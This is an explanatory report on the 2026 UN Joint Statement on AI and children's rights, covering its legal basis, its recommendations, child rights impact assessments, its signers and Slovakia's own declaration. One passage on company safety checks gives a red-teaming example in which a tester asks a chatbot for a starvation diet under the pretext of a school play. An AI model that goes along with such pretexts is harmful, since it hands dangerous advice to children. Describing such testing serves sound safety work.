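# The 2026 UN Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child

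## What did the UN agencies publish in January 2026, and what law does it rest on?

The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) recommends how governments, companies and international organisations should build and govern AI so that it respects the rights of people under 18. Thirteen co-signatories launched it on 19 January 2026 in Geneva, at the headquarters of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. The other twelve were the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child; UNICEF, the UN's fund for children; the International Labour Organization; the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a body of national parliaments; UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency; UNICRI, its crime research institute; the Office for Disarmament Affairs; the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights; the Secretary-General's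 special representatives for children and armed conflict and on violence against children; the Special Rapporteur on the sale, sexual exploitation and sexual abuse of children, an independent expert; and Safe Online, a UNICEF-backed investment platform that works against child sexual abuse material. Lennon (2026) covered the statement for UN News, the UN's news service, in *From deepfakes to grooming*, which the site Global Issues republished on 26 January.

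The Joint Statement covers eleven areas, ranging from data protection to the environmental impact of AI. One of them, child safety, includes deepfakes and grooming. Although the drafters of the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child could not have known this technology, the signers apply the treaty to it in all eleven areas.

### The Convention

That treaty is the *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 20 November 1989 and which came into force the following September. A state that joins takes on duties towards every child within its jurisdiction. By March 2026 the UN counted 196 parties, every eligible state except the United States, which signed the treaty in 1995 but never ratified it. The US absence matters more for AI than for most subjects because several of the companies that build the leading models are American.

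Article 1 of the treaty defines a child as anyone under eighteen, unless the law that applies to the child sets an earlier age of majority. The Joint Statement omits that exception. A seventeen-year-old whom national law already treats as an adult is therefore a child under the Joint Statement but possibly not under the treaty.

Much of the Joint Statement applies a few ideas from the Convention. The best known is the child's best interests, which article 3 makes "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children. The drafters chose "a" deliberately and wrote "the paramount consideration" for adoption, so in other matters a child's interests matter a great deal but can be outweighed. For example, an education ministry choosing an AI tutor for its schools has to consider the tutor's effects on pupils' learning and privacy as well as its price.

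Evolving capacities is the idea, from article 5, that adults should adjust how they guide children in using their rights as the children mature. For example, it is ordinary for a parent to read a six-year-old's conversations with a chatbot, but secretly reading a sixteen-year-old's probably intrudes on her privacy.

Under article 12, the right to be heard, children who can form a view are entitled to express it in all matters affecting them, and adults must give that view weight according to the child's age and maturity. A regulator drafting rules for chatbots should therefore ask some of the teenagers who use chatbots for their views.

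These ideas do not settle every case, because the Convention also guarantees children freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek information (article 13), privacy (article 16) and protection from violence and sexual abuse (article 19). Software that scans private messages for signs of an abuser helps protect children from abuse but somewhat limits their privacy and freedom of expression. The treaty has no general ranking for such conflicts, and neither does the Joint Statement. Where rights seem to compete, the Statement calls on states to "follow due process" to work out what is in the child's best interests. Several of the disputes over remedies for AI harms begin with these conflicts between rights.

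### The protocol on sexual exploitation

The more exact law on sexual exploitation is in a separate treaty, the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2000) on the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography. Parties to the Convention need not join the Protocol, but it binds any state that does. It has been in force since January 2002 and has more than 170 parties. A state that has signed but not ratified the Convention may also join, as the United States did in 2002. Such states answer only for their record under the Protocol, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (2014) has set reporting rules that cover them.

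The central duty, in article 3, requires each party to make it a crime to produce, distribute, import, export, offer or sell "child pornography", or to possess it for any of those purposes. Article 2 defines the term broadly as any representation, "by whatever means", of a child in real or simulated explicit sexual activity, or any representation of a child's sexual parts for primarily sexual purposes.

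Specialists have since dropped the treaty's own term and now usually say "child sexual abuse material", meaning images, video or other material showing the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. ECPAT (2025), a network of organisations that campaign against the sexual exploitation of children, advises against any use of the word "pornography" for this material because it considers sexualised material depicting a child to be a form of abuse in itself. The Committee recommends the same change.

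The Protocol's definition from 2000 seems to cover a fabricated nude of a real schoolgirl easily, since the image represents a child and the definition applies however it was made. It is less clear whether the definition covers a realistic picture of a child who has never existed. In its guidelines on the Protocol, which the United Nations published in 2019, the Committee voiced deep concern about drawings and "virtual representations" of non-existing children, and it *encouraged* states to cover them in their criminal law. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Committee writes that states "must" criminalise something when it thinks the treaty requires them to. The softer verb suggests that the Committee did not think the treaty required states to criminalise these images, and it leaves room for national laws to differ on wholly synthetic ones.

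Grooming fits the Protocol even less closely, since the Protocol does not mention it. The Committee considers that grooming may still be an offence under the treaty, because groomers often produce and spread abuse material in the process. This reasoning may not cover an offender who has so far only talked to a child.

### What generative AI adds

A generative model produces new text, pictures or sound after training on very large collections of existing examples. For text, engineers train a neural network to predict the next fragment of a word across an enormous body of writing. To answer a user, the program picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Further training on sample answers and people's ratings of them turns the predictor into a chatbot.

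Many image generators use diffusion. Engineers add random noise to captioned pictures and train a network to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the user's description. A user can also have the program redraw part of an existing photograph, or train the model a little further on a small set of pictures of one person until it reproduces that person's face.

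An offender can now make a sexual image of a child from an ordinary school photograph, without ever having been in the same room as the child. Text models also make it easier to keep up a friendly, plausible conversation for weeks.

Some terms for the resulting harms have no settled definition. Abuse material counts as AI-generated when a model made or altered it, so the term covers both images of invented children and altered photographs of real ones. UN News' *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse,’ UNICEF warns* (2026) defines deepfakes as images, videos or audio manipulated or generated with AI, and UNICEF USA's *UNICEF Urges Action to Protect Children from AI-Generated Sexual Content* adds that they are designed to look real. Both definitions would include a picture of a person who does not exist. In the narrower sense, which is more useful here, a deepfake shows a real person doing or saying something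 they did not. Classmates who share a sexual deepfake of a real child therefore know who it depicts. Under this narrower definition, such a deepfake is also always child sexual abuse material.

Grooming means building a child's trust, online or in person, in order to abuse the child sexually. It often leads to sexual extortion, in which the offender threatens to spread sexual images of the victim unless the victim provides money, more images or sexual acts. Until recently, the offender usually needed a real image coaxed or stolen from the child. Lennon reports that offenders can now generate an explicit fake of a real child and use that instead. INTERPOL's *Appropriate terminology* classifies both grooming and AI-generated abuse material as technology-facilitated child sexual abuse, and warns that such harm often moves between online and in-person settings.

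The Joint Statement covers much more than generative models. The signers define AI as technologies that let computers perform tasks "typically associated with human intelligence". This definition includes the recommendation systems behind video feeds and the scoring systems that a school or welfare office might use.

### General comment No. 25

The Committee had already explained how the Convention applies to the digital environment in General Comment No. 25, which it adopted on 4 February 2021, according to Power Law Africa's *UN Committee adopts General Comment on children’s digital rights* (2021). The Committee is the body of independent experts that reviews how states apply the treaty, and its general comments set out how it reads the treaty on particular subjects. The drafting of No. 25 included a consultation with 709 children in 28 countries.

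Several of the Joint Statement's demands already appear in the Committee's text, *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights*. The Committee said states should require companies to carry out child rights impact assessments, which are structured checks, before and after release, of how a product affects each of children's rights, and to publish the results. It also said that filters and other restrictions on what children can see should be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and that parents' monitoring of a child should fit the child's evolving capacities. The general comment is stricter than the Joint Statement on advertising. It calls on states to ban by law the profiling of children of any age for commercial purposes, while the Joint Statement refers more generally to protecting children from commercial exploitation.

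The second paragraph of the general comment lists artificial intelligence as part of the digital environment, alongside technologies such as augmented reality and robotics. The Committee was writing nearly two years before the release of ChatGPT and did not specifically address chatbots or image generators. It did discuss automated systems at some length, and wrote that states should ensure that nobody uses them to influence children's behaviour or emotions. People worried about companion chatbots, the conversational systems that people use as friends or partners, could still cite that passage today.

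Lennon is wrong to write that in 2021 "new language was attached" to the Convention. Nobody has added text about the digital environment to the treaty. Amending it requires a proposal from a state, a conference of the parties, the approval of the General Assembly and acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. The United Nations entry for the Convention lists only one amendment, from 1995, to article 43(2), on the size of the Committee. The Committee can adopt a general comment alone, without any of these steps. A government that dislikes a general comment can argue that the Committee has misread the treaty, but it could not use that argument against an amendment it had accepted.

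### Was the Joint Statement the first of its kind?

In the launch invitation, *High-level launch and signing ceremony of the Joint Statement*, Zavazava (2025) called the text "the first international document dedicated specifically to child rights" in the context of AI. Cosmas Zavazava directs ITU's development bureau, so this was the host agency's official position. General comment No. 25 does not contradict the claim, since it covers the digital environment as a whole.

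UNICEF (2020) released a draft of its policy guidance on AI for children in September 2020, with funding from Finland's foreign ministry. A second version followed in 2021. It drew on the Convention, according to the UN Innovation Network's *Policy Guidance on AI for Children* page, and set out nine requirements for child-centred AI, including privacy, fairness and inclusion. According to UNICEF's *AI for children* project page, governments and companies tried out the draft and produced eight case studies, and UNICEF held a global forum on the subject at the end of 2021. The Joint Statement cites the 2021 version twice in its endnotes.

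A newer edition of UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, version 3.0, came out in December 2025, a few weeks before the Joint Statement's launch in Geneva. It has ten requirements instead of nine. The additions cover AI companions, AI-generated abuse material, training datasets that contain illegal content, child labour in the AI supply chain, and AI in armed conflict. Much of this overlaps with the Joint Statement. UNICEF presented the new edition at the same ITU working group meeting that hosted the launch.

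So the claim is wrong as ITU worded it, but the Joint Statement may well be the first joint text on children and AI with such broad backing. UNICEF's guidance is the advice of a single agency, whereas the Joint Statement is backed by the Committee that monitors the treaty, the UN's human rights office and eleven others. No earlier joint text of that breadth has been found. Lennon was more careful than the invitation and told his readers that the concern was far from new.

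### The gap the signers describe

The signers also write that the Convention and its protocols protect children whatever the technology involved but "do not directly address AI". That is true of texts from 1989 and 2000, but a treaty can cover a technology without naming it. The Protocol does not mention smartphones, yet a state that has joined it must still punish people who distribute abuse material by phone. The signers largely accept this, and describe a need to consolidate existing guidance and add to it where necessary so that states can regulate effectively. They ask for a clearer reading of the law and do not propose a new treaty.

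They also write that most AI tools, and the models underneath them, "are not designed with children and their well-being in mind". None of the document's 33 endnotes supports this claim, but it is plausible. The Committee wrote much the same about the digital environment in 2021, and a general-purpose chatbot built for adults that children use for homework is an easy example. The Joint Statement gives no evidence of how many products fit the description or how badly they serve children.

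Finally, the signers write that children, teachers and parents lack AI literacy, and that the officials who would have to regulate these systems need training in AI governance, data protection and carrying out child rights impact assessments.

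## What does the Joint Statement ask governments, companies and UN bodies to do?

The Joint Statement, as published by ITU, contains 55 recommendations in eleven numbered areas. Area 1 is for governments, and area 2 is for UN bodies and other international organisations. Area 3, on accountability, mostly concerns governments and companies. The other eight areas are organised by subject, and only nine of their 36 recommendations name anyone to carry them out. For example, the Joint Statement says that "digital divides should be addressed", but not whether an education ministry, a telephone company or a development bank should do it.

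### Governments

Much of area 1 concerns ordinary administration. The Joint Statement asks governments to make clear which public bodies have authority over children's rights in AI, fund the work adequately, and collect data on AI and children that can be broken down by group. Clear authority matters because, when a school adopts a chatbot, the education ministry, the data protection authority and the consumer regulator can each assume that another has checked it.

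The Joint Statement also asks governments to assess the risks of AI systems, partly through child rights impact assessments, and to make the results available in language that children understand. Children whose rights an AI system has violated should have an effective remedy, through courts and procedures they can follow.

Under area 3, governments should protect children from violations by companies and set out in law who is liable when an AI system harms a child. They should also make clear that they expect companies based in their territory to respect children's rights "throughout their operations". Because AI developers and the children who use their products are often in different countries, this recommendation would give the few governments that host the leading developers some responsibility for children elsewhere.

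### Companies and UN bodies

The requests to companies build on the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard under which companies should find out how they affect people's rights and deal with any harm. The Joint Statement asks companies to explain how their AI systems work at every stage, from design to use, and to offer a complaint channel that children and their parents can use. It also asks for regular audits and child rights impact assessments.

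Such checks can involve, for example, a classifier, which is a program that sorts content into categories. It might score each of a chatbot's answers for sexual content and block those above a cut-off. The checks can also include adversarial testing, in which testers try to get past the safeguards. A tester might ask a chatbot for a starvation diet and claim it is for a character in a school play.

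The Joint Statement asks UN bodies and other international organisations to write children's rights into their AI policies, create a unit or at least a contact point for the subject, and produce more guidance. Most of the signers belong to the UN system, so they could have started on these measures right after the launch. The signers also want charities and campaign groups to have seats on advisory bodies and AI ethics committees.

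### Child safety, point by point

Area 4 has twelve points, more than any other area. In 4a, the signers ask for every effort to prevent violence against children and their exploitation through AI. Their list of harmful content includes abuse material, deepfakes, misinformation, gambling and material that promotes eating disorders. The signers do not separate content that is a crime almost everywhere from content that is legal for adults in most countries. Companies need this distinction because they should block abuse material for everyone but may only need to keep gambling promotions away from minors.

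In point 4b, the most concrete in the document, the signers ask governments to explicitly criminalise, investigate and punish all online sexual abuse and exploitation of children committed with AI. This includes AI-generated or altered abuse material and grooming, which the Protocol of 2000 does not mention. The signers do not say whether "AI-generated" covers pictures of children who have never existed. *Corporate Reporting on Child Rights Impacts in Relation to the Digital Environment*, UNICEF's guidance for businesses by Rose, Galea Baron and colleagues, says that abuse material is not limited to depictions of a "real" child. The second half of 4b adds that measures to keep content away from children must meet the usual conditions in international law for limiting freedom of expression.

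Several points concern product design. Governments should consider requiring platforms to check users' ages where necessary and proportionate (4c). Products likely to affect children should have privacy protections and safety filters from the start, but the filters should not block age-appropriate information (4d). A filter that blocks every mention of sex, for instance, also blocks a thirteen-year-old's question about puberty. Marketing tools and recommendation algorithms should not target children with harmful or illegal content (4e). AI that imitates human interaction should have safeguards against "unhealthy emotional attachment" (4f), though the signers do not say how a designer would recognise such attachment.

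Point 4g is hard to parse, but it seems to ask developers to choose training data responsibly, stress-test their models repeatedly, and build protection against deliberate misuse into the models during development. Removing abuse images from the training data, for example, makes it harder for a model to produce new ones.

Point 4h covers armed conflict. The signers want people to keep close control of every military decision to use force. They also want safeguards against military uses of AI that disproportionately affect children, such as autonomous weapons in conflict zones where children may be at risk. That includes almost every war zone, since almost all of them have children in them. The signers do not ask for a ban on autonomous weapons, and they do not specify whether a person must approve each strike or may simply supervise a system that picks its own targets. An army would need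 to know this before buying such weapons. Point 4a covers another danger in war, AI-generated content that promotes the recruitment of children.

In 4i, the signers say platforms should protect children by using AI to detect bullying, exploitation and grooming early, with people overseeing the system.

The last three points are about help after something has gone wrong. Governments should provide confidential ways for children to report harm (4j), psychologists and social workers who understand AI-related abuse (4k), and specialised services for children in conflict with the law who are affected by AI systems (4l). A fourteen-year-old who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate could fall under both 4b and 4l, so the government should both bring him to justice and offer him specialised help. The Joint Statement does not say when such a child should face prosecution.

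### Data, inclusion, the environment and education

In area 5, on data protection, the Joint Statement says AI systems should obtain consent from parents or other caregivers before collecting data, collect only what they need and store it securely. It objects to companies making money from children's data and attention, and to training models on children's data without consent. In area 6, it applies the best-interests principle to AI and asks developers to work with people who know children, such as teachers and psychologists.

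Area 7, on non-discrimination, calls for AI tools that work for children with disabilities, in many languages and in remote places, and for checks for bias by gender, ethnicity or disability. Area 8 calls for a diverse group of children to take part at every stage, from policy to the design and review of models, which would be hard for a company that updates its model every few weeks.

The recommendations on the environment (area 9) call for AI to help with climate modelling and energy efficiency. They also call for assessing and reducing the harm that AI's own energy use, carbon emissions and mining for raw materials may do to children. The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in school education*, an official assessment of guidelines for schools, cites workshops in which 22 young people aged 13 to 18 also voiced strong concern about the environmental impact of generative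 AI.

Area 10 is about training. Officials, members of parliament, teachers, police officers and judges should learn about AI, and the people who design AI should learn about children's rights.

In area 11, the signers ask schools to teach technical and critical AI literacy, so that children understand how AI works and how it relates to their rights. They also want lessons outside school, guidance for parents, public campaigns and money for research. They want education policies to include AI only where this is appropriate and "based on evidence". If schools followed this condition, many would adopt AI more slowly. *A child rights audit of GenAI in EdTech* (Atabey, Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025) examined five AI tools that British pupils and teachers use and found limited evidence that they improve learning.

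### How a child rights impact assessment works

The signers rely on child rights impact assessments for both governments and companies, and cite a 2025 UNICEF toolbox on how to do one. UNICEF's *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment* describes the toolbox's six parts. The main one is a spreadsheet that an assessment team fills in step by step and that produces some results automatically. The others are detailed guidance for assessors, a quick guide, advice on consulting children, introductory slides and answers to common questions. The detailed guidance, UNICEF's *Guidance for Assessors*, includes sample measures for preventing or reducing harm.

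Governments were the first to use child rights impact assessments, to see how a policy would affect children, and companies took them up later. UNICEF hired the consultancy BSR to study existing practice before it built the toolbox. There is no single method, but Erwin-Rose, Darnton and Ogunleye found in *Child Rights Impact Assessments in Relation to the Digital Environment* that most versions follow the same seven steps. The team defines what it is assessing, gathers data, consults children and experts, and assesses the effects on children's rights. It then decides what to change, communicates its findings and repeats the exercise as circumstances change.

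Unlike an ordinary corporate risk assessment, this one covers risks to children instead of risks to the business, and it starts from every right in the Convention, including those that have nothing to do with safety. The team ranks the problems by severity, which depends on how grave the harm is, how many children it affects, and whether anyone can undo it. The company should deal with every problem, but if it can't deal with them all at once, it should start with the most severe. It should avoid a harm if it can, and otherwise reduce it, restore what the child has lost, or provide a remedy.

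Few companies do this. Erwin-Rose and colleagues could review only eight child rights assessments of technology products, four of them confidential, along with 35 broader human rights assessments. They also interviewed 28 groups of companies, officials, researchers and campaigners. Companies tended to focus on safety and neglect other rights, such as children's right to take part in decisions. Rose and colleagues separately reviewed 195 reports by 95 companies and found meaningful information about children's digital rights in only 17 per cent.

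Legal pressure seems to encourage impact assessments. The London School of Economics article *Child rights impact assessment* (2025) found good practice mainly where governments had introduced data protection rules or where UNICEF and others had lobbied telephone companies. South Korea requires privacy assessments only of public bodies, but cuts fines by up to 30 per cent for organisations that completed one in advance. According to UNICEF Innocenti's *Impact and Risk Assessments* (2025), these assessments have become standard among Korea's large digital companies, but small firms rarely do them voluntarily.

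The Scottish Parliament's *United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act* (2024) requires ministers to prepare and publish an impact assessment for strategic decisions about children's rights and wellbeing. The Scottish Government did one for its guidelines on AI in schools, and officials signed it off on 23 January 2026, four days after the Joint Statement's launch in Geneva. They drew on research with children as young as seven, went through the Convention article by article, and revised the guidelines, including by adding an explanation of what happens if a child objects to using AI in lessons. They also removed all references to chatbots after the Children and Young People's Commissioner raised concerns about them.

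The consultation clearly changed the guidelines, which many such exercises fail to do. But officials started the assessment in November 2025, five months after they began work on the guidelines, and identified no negative impacts. They also listed article 36, on exploitation, as both positively affected and unaffected. Deleting the word "chatbot" from a document does not remove chatbots from classrooms, and teachers may now have less advice about them. Scotland's practice seems uneven more generally. *External review of Scottish Government Child Rights and Wellbeing Impact Assessments (CRWIAs)* (Yuen, 2026) reports that the children's rights alliance Together reviewed ten of these assessments and found both promising practice and room for improvement.

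### A worked example: a homework chatbot

Suppose a company wants to sell schools a chatbot that helps 13-year-olds with their homework. The company and its decisions are invented, but several of the risks come from real products that Atabey and colleagues audited.

The assessment team first defines the scope. Pupils will use the chatbot at school and at home, and will sometimes type in information about classmates who have not agreed to this, so the team must consider those classmates too. It then gathers data from a trial and consults pupils, teachers and child protection specialists. Some topics, such as abuse at home, are better discussed with specialists than with pupils, and UNICEF's *Spotlight guidance on best practices for stakeholder engagement with children in D-CRIAs* covers when companies should not consult children directly. Next, the team goes through the rights.

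| Right (article of the Convention) | Risk the team finds | Change the company makes | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education (28, 29) | Pupils copy finished answers and practise less | The chatbot gives hints first and a full solution only after an attempt | Test scores from a trial with and without the chatbot |
| Privacy (16) | Advertising trackers start when a pupil logs in | The company removes the trackers and deletes chats after 30 days | A list of the data it collects and how long it keeps each item |
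| Protection from exploitation (32, 36) | Engineers plan to train the next model on pupils' essays | The company keeps pupils' work out of training | Its rule on training data and an outside auditor's findings |
| Expression and information (13, 17) | The safety filter blocks questions about puberty and the Holocaust | Engineers narrow the filter, and the chatbot tells pupils when it has blocked something | The share of ordinary school questions that the filter blocks |
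| Life, health and protection from violence (6, 19, 24) | A pupil mentions self-harm and gets a cheerful reply about fractions | The chatbot gives a helpline number and alerts a trained member of staff | How many test messages it catches, how many false alarms it raises and how fast staff respond |
| Non-discrimination and disability (2, 23) | Explanations are worse for pupils still learning English, and screen readers fail | Engineers fix both and test again with the pupils concerned | Accuracy by language group and the results of accessibility tests |
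| Parental guidance and evolving capacities (5) | Parents ask to read every conversation | Parents see subjects and time spent but no transcripts | The rule, in words that a 13-year-old understands |
| Being heard (12) | No pupil had a say in the design | The company consults a varied group of pupils and adds a complaint button | What pupils asked for and what the company changed |

In an audit, Atabey and colleagues found that MagicSchool AI, a tool for teachers and pupils, exposed children by default to commercial tracking, including by advertisers from adult sites. Microsoft's Copilot also activated advertising trackers when a child used it. The researchers found chatbots that gave misleading assurances or unsafe answers, and they warned that overreliance on Copilot could weaken pupils' core skills.

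The self-harm problem ranks first by severity because, although it will affect few pupils, a bad answer could contribute to a death, which nobody can undo. The trackers come next because they affect every pupil, and the company cannot get the data back once advertisers have it. A wrongly blocked history question is annoying but easy to fix, so it can wait a little. A company that ranked the problems by risk to its own business might put the trackers first because they could lead to a fine.

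The self-harm alert also shows why the published figures need care. Suppose pupils write a million messages a week, and 200 of them reveal a risk of self-harm. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of those finds 180. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other messages, it produces almost 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in fifty is genuine. A company that published only the 90 per cent figure would make the system look excellent. For systems that remove harmful content, Rose and colleagues recommend looking at both the share of harmful content the system finds and the share of its removals that were correct, and explaining the numbers in words.

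They also advise companies to withhold details of their detection methods that an abuser could exploit, and figures so small that readers could identify a child. Companies should keep old reports online so that readers can compare years. UNICEF Innocenti adds that complete assessments often contain sensitive information, so the public will usually see a summary.

Companies need to keep assessing a product after its release. Erwin-Rose and colleagues point out that children often use products in ways that adults did not imagine. If pupils start talking at midnight to a homework chatbot about their loneliness, they are using it in a way the company did not assess, and the team should review it again.

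### What could a regulator check?

A regulator could fairly easily check whether a country has followed some of the recommendations, such as those for a law against AI-generated abuse material, a named authority and a complaint channel for children. Most of the rest would be difficult to test. None of the 55 recommendations has a deadline or a numerical target. Governments should provide a "sufficient" budget and companies should carry out "regular" audits, but the Joint Statement doesn't specify how large the budget should be or how often the audits should happen.

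The Joint Statement is also unclear about whether companies should publish their assessments. It asks governments to make sure that the public can read assessments, but doesn't mention publication when it asks companies to carry them out. General comment No. 25 was clearer, since the Committee wanted states to require companies to publish them.

The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, a statutory code for online services that children are likely to use, is more exact than the Joint Statement. It has 15 standards, and according to MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design*, researchers could use them to audit the same five education tools that Atabey and colleagues had examined. But the code is based on one country's data protection law. The Joint Statement is for almost every government in the world and covers everything from school software to weapons, so it could hardly be as specific throughout,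 although it could have included a date for reviewing progress.

5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), which Amnesty International and many other groups signed, urges governments to keep AI systems away from children until an independent party has shown that they are safe. The groups cite four points of the Joint Statement in support of assessing products and fixing problems before release. Those points ask for assessments and safe design, but none makes release depend on the results of an assessment. A company could assess a product honestly, find a serious risk, promise to work on it and still release it.

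The campaigners' rule would close that gap for the homework chatbot, where testing before release is a small burden compared with the possible harm. But their wording covers any AI system that may "affect" children, which makes the rule harder to apply. It would include software used to route ambulances or to decide whether a parent gets a loan. A rule limited to products that children use directly, or that schools and welfare offices use to make decisions about them, would be much easier to enforce.

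### Recommendations that conflict

Some of the recommendations are difficult to follow together. The clearest case is parental consent. The Joint Statement says AI systems should obtain it before they collect a child's personal data (5b). It defines a child as anyone under 18 and sets no age at which children can decide for themselves, so a seventeen-year-old would need a parent's consent.

A fifteen-year-old may want to ask a chatbot about contraception, or about her father's violence. If the chatbot needs her parents' consent, she may have to explain herself to the person she is afraid of. The confidential reporting channels in 4j could have the same problem if they use AI, because they would collect her data too. The problem also affects impact assessments. Erwin-Rose and colleagues suggest that a company surveying children who identify as LGBTQIA+ might stop parents from seeing the answers,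 but a parent who has to approve the survey will probably ask what it is about.

The Committee had already addressed this in General comment No. 25, which allows consent to come from the child or, depending on the child's age and capacity, from a parent, and exempts counselling services for children from any parental consent requirement. The Joint Statement recalls the general comment in its introduction but does not repeat the exemption. A government that turns 5b into law should include it.

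Detection and confidentiality also conflict, because looking for grooming (4i) limits children's privacy and is hard to combine with collecting only necessary data (5b). The signers propose human oversight, which helps when the software makes a mistake but also means that a stranger may read a child's private messages. The long dispute over scanning encrypted messages is partly about this trade-off.

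The homework chatbot has a smaller version of the problem. If a pupil writes that her mother hits her, an alert to the school may protect her, or it may lead to a phone call home that makes things worse. The company can at least tell pupils in advance what the chatbot will pass on and to whom, and send alerts to someone trained in child protection. Some pupils will keep quiet because of the warning, which is a real drawback.

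Fairness and data minimisation also conflict, though less obviously. To find out whether the chatbot works less well for disabled pupils or those from ethnic minorities than for others (7d), the company has to know which pupils belong to those groups, which is sensitive information it should avoid collecting. A reasonable solution is to test the chatbot before release with a few hundred volunteers who have agreed to share those details, and to collect no such information from everyone else.

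## Who signed it, did Slovakia, and is anyone bound by it?

None of the Joint Statement's thirteen co-signatories is a state. There is no evidence that Slovakia signed it. The document creates no legal duties for anyone, although many governments have joined treaties that already require some of what it recommends.

### From Tbilisi to Geneva

The idea for the joint statement came from Sophie Kiladze, a professor at Grigol Robakidze University in Tbilisi, who was then vice-chair of the Committee and later became its chair. She gave this account at a Tbilisi conference whose proceedings were published as *Child Rights and Digital Environment, including AI* (2025). In early 2024 she raised AI with the Committee, which set up a working group and chose her to coordinate it. After a joint event in Geneva in September 2024 with ITU, UNICRI's centre for AI and robotics, and the interior ministry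 of the United Arab Emirates, Kiladze suggested to her partners that several international organisations write a set of recommendations together.

Her university hosted the conference from 10 to 12 March 2025. About 1,200 children and adults from around 60 countries took part, some of them online. The adults discussed the first draft in a closed session, and the children answered three questions about what they wanted in it. Their answers fill about fifteen pages of the proceedings, in a chapter whose title begins "Joint Statement on AI and Child Rights". Despite that title, the organisations do not appear to have issued an earlier statement in Tbilisi. Irakli Beridze, who heads UNICRI's centre, told the conference that the statement "has not yet been adopted".

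Eight bodies were working on the text at that point. Six became co-signatories: ITU, the Committee, UNICRI, UNESCO, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) and the special representative on violence against children. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the Council of Europe did not, and neither seems to have said why. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, remained interested in the subject. Three weeks after the Tbilisi conference, the head of its digital governance department gave the talk published as *Child protection at the heart of the Council of Europe's tools* (Kloth).

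Seven co-signatories joined after Tbilisi. UNICEF was the most important, since Zavazava names it, ITU and the Committee as the three bodies that led the year of drafting. The seven also included the Office for Disarmament Affairs and the special representative for children and armed conflict, which may be why the final text covers autonomous weapons.

Zavazava writes that more than 60 institutions contributed to the drafting, among them governments, universities and "major technology companies". He does not name the companies or describe their proposals. Their engineers could have told the drafters what a safety filter can do, but the companies also had an interest in weaker demands. Without seeing the companies' comments, outsiders can't tell whether this expertise or this interest had more influence.

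The campaigners have been more open about their part. 5Rights, a British charity for children's rights online, says it co-hosted the Tbilisi conference and organised joint submissions from other groups. Its *Children are not test subjects* describes the whole year as one of "engagement led by 5Rights", which gives the charity more credit than Zavazava or Kiladze does. The charity's honorary president, Baroness Kidron, spoke in Tbilisi and at the signing.

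Zavazava says the drafters gave the views of children from all five UN regions "due weight", the standard in article 12 of the Convention. But he does not mention any passage that changed because of what a child said.

The statement cites earlier work by some of its co-signatories. Six of its 33 endnotes cite UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Two others cite a resolution on AI that the IPU's member parliaments adopted in October 2024. These two notes support the passages on using parliaments' powers and training their members, both of which IPU (2026) highlighted when it announced its signature.

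The launch on 19 January 2026 was a side event at a meeting of the ITU Council's working group on child online protection. The group spent the day on related subjects, including the threats that conversational AI poses to children. Zavazava's programme allotted 75 minutes to the launch, including ten for a "symbolic signing by co-signing organizations". Krause's *Artificial intelligence to advance children's rights* reports that a speaker called Emma asked for a child protection mode that lets children use an application safely instead of shutting them out.

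### Signers, supporters and states

The Joint Statement has thirteen co-signatories. Dozens of co-branding organisations, including Krause's employer, the German foundation Stiftung Digitale Chancen, support the text but did not sign it.

The number of co-branding organisations is uncertain. In December 2025 Zavazava wrote of "over 60", but by 22 January the publication page, ITU's *Joint Statement* (2025), gave "more than 50". Both figures could be right if the first included the thirteen co-signatories, or some organisations may have dropped out. ITU has not explained the difference.

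News reports gave conflicting counts of the signers. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications, a group of communications authorities mostly from former Soviet states, reported in *24th Meeting of Council Working Group on Child Online Protection Concludes* (2026) that "60 stakeholders" had signed the document. That figure seems to combine the signers with the supporters. IPU was more accurate when it said it had joined "a dozen UN bodies and international organizations", which makes thirteen signers including IPU.

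Governments took part in other ways. Some contributed to the drafting, according to Zavazava, and diplomats, including Georgia's ambassador, attended the ceremony. *Revaz Lominadze took part in a high-level event on Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement by the Permanent Mission of Georgia in Geneva, describes the speeches and mentions the signing but does not state that he signed anything. A government could therefore attend the launch, approve of the text and appear in the photographs without signing it.

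States also did not approve the text through their membership of ITU. ITU's record of the working group's meeting shows that the Secretary-General submitted the Joint Statement "for information", which means that nobody had to vote on it. Almost every state belongs to ITU, and most national parliaments belong to IPU, but the staff of these organisations do not commit their members by signing a list of recommendations. Zavazava's description of the text as a "unified global position" is therefore an overstatement.

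### What Slovakia did

Slovakia has its own joint declaration on children and AI, which is easy to confuse with the joint statement from Geneva. The Slovak term for the declaration, *spoločné vyhlásenie*, can also mean "joint statement".

The main account comes from Radoslav Štefánek, a state secretary and the Slovak government's plenipotentiary for AI. He says in *Záväzok Slovenska k ochrane detí na internete v ére umelej inteligencie* ("Slovakia's commitment to protecting children online in the age of artificial intelligence") that the government held two round tables in 2025. The first, on 13 August, brought together the police, the prosecutor general's office, the data protection authority, the children's commissioner, the education ministry and others. It led to a legal analysis in which the Slovak Bar Association looked for gaps in the laws on a person's likeness, personal data and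 child abuse, and proposed new rules to close them.

The justice and interior ministries and the mobile operators' association joined the second round table on 1 October, where the participants adopted their declaration. They promised to apply existing law more effectively, improve teaching about online safety, and consider a special law on protecting children online, possibly with a minimum age for social media. Individual institutions also took on tasks due by December 2025 at the latest: reviewing school programmes, looking into state apps for age checks and parental controls, and preparing campaigns for parents and grandparents on identity theft and the dangers of AI.

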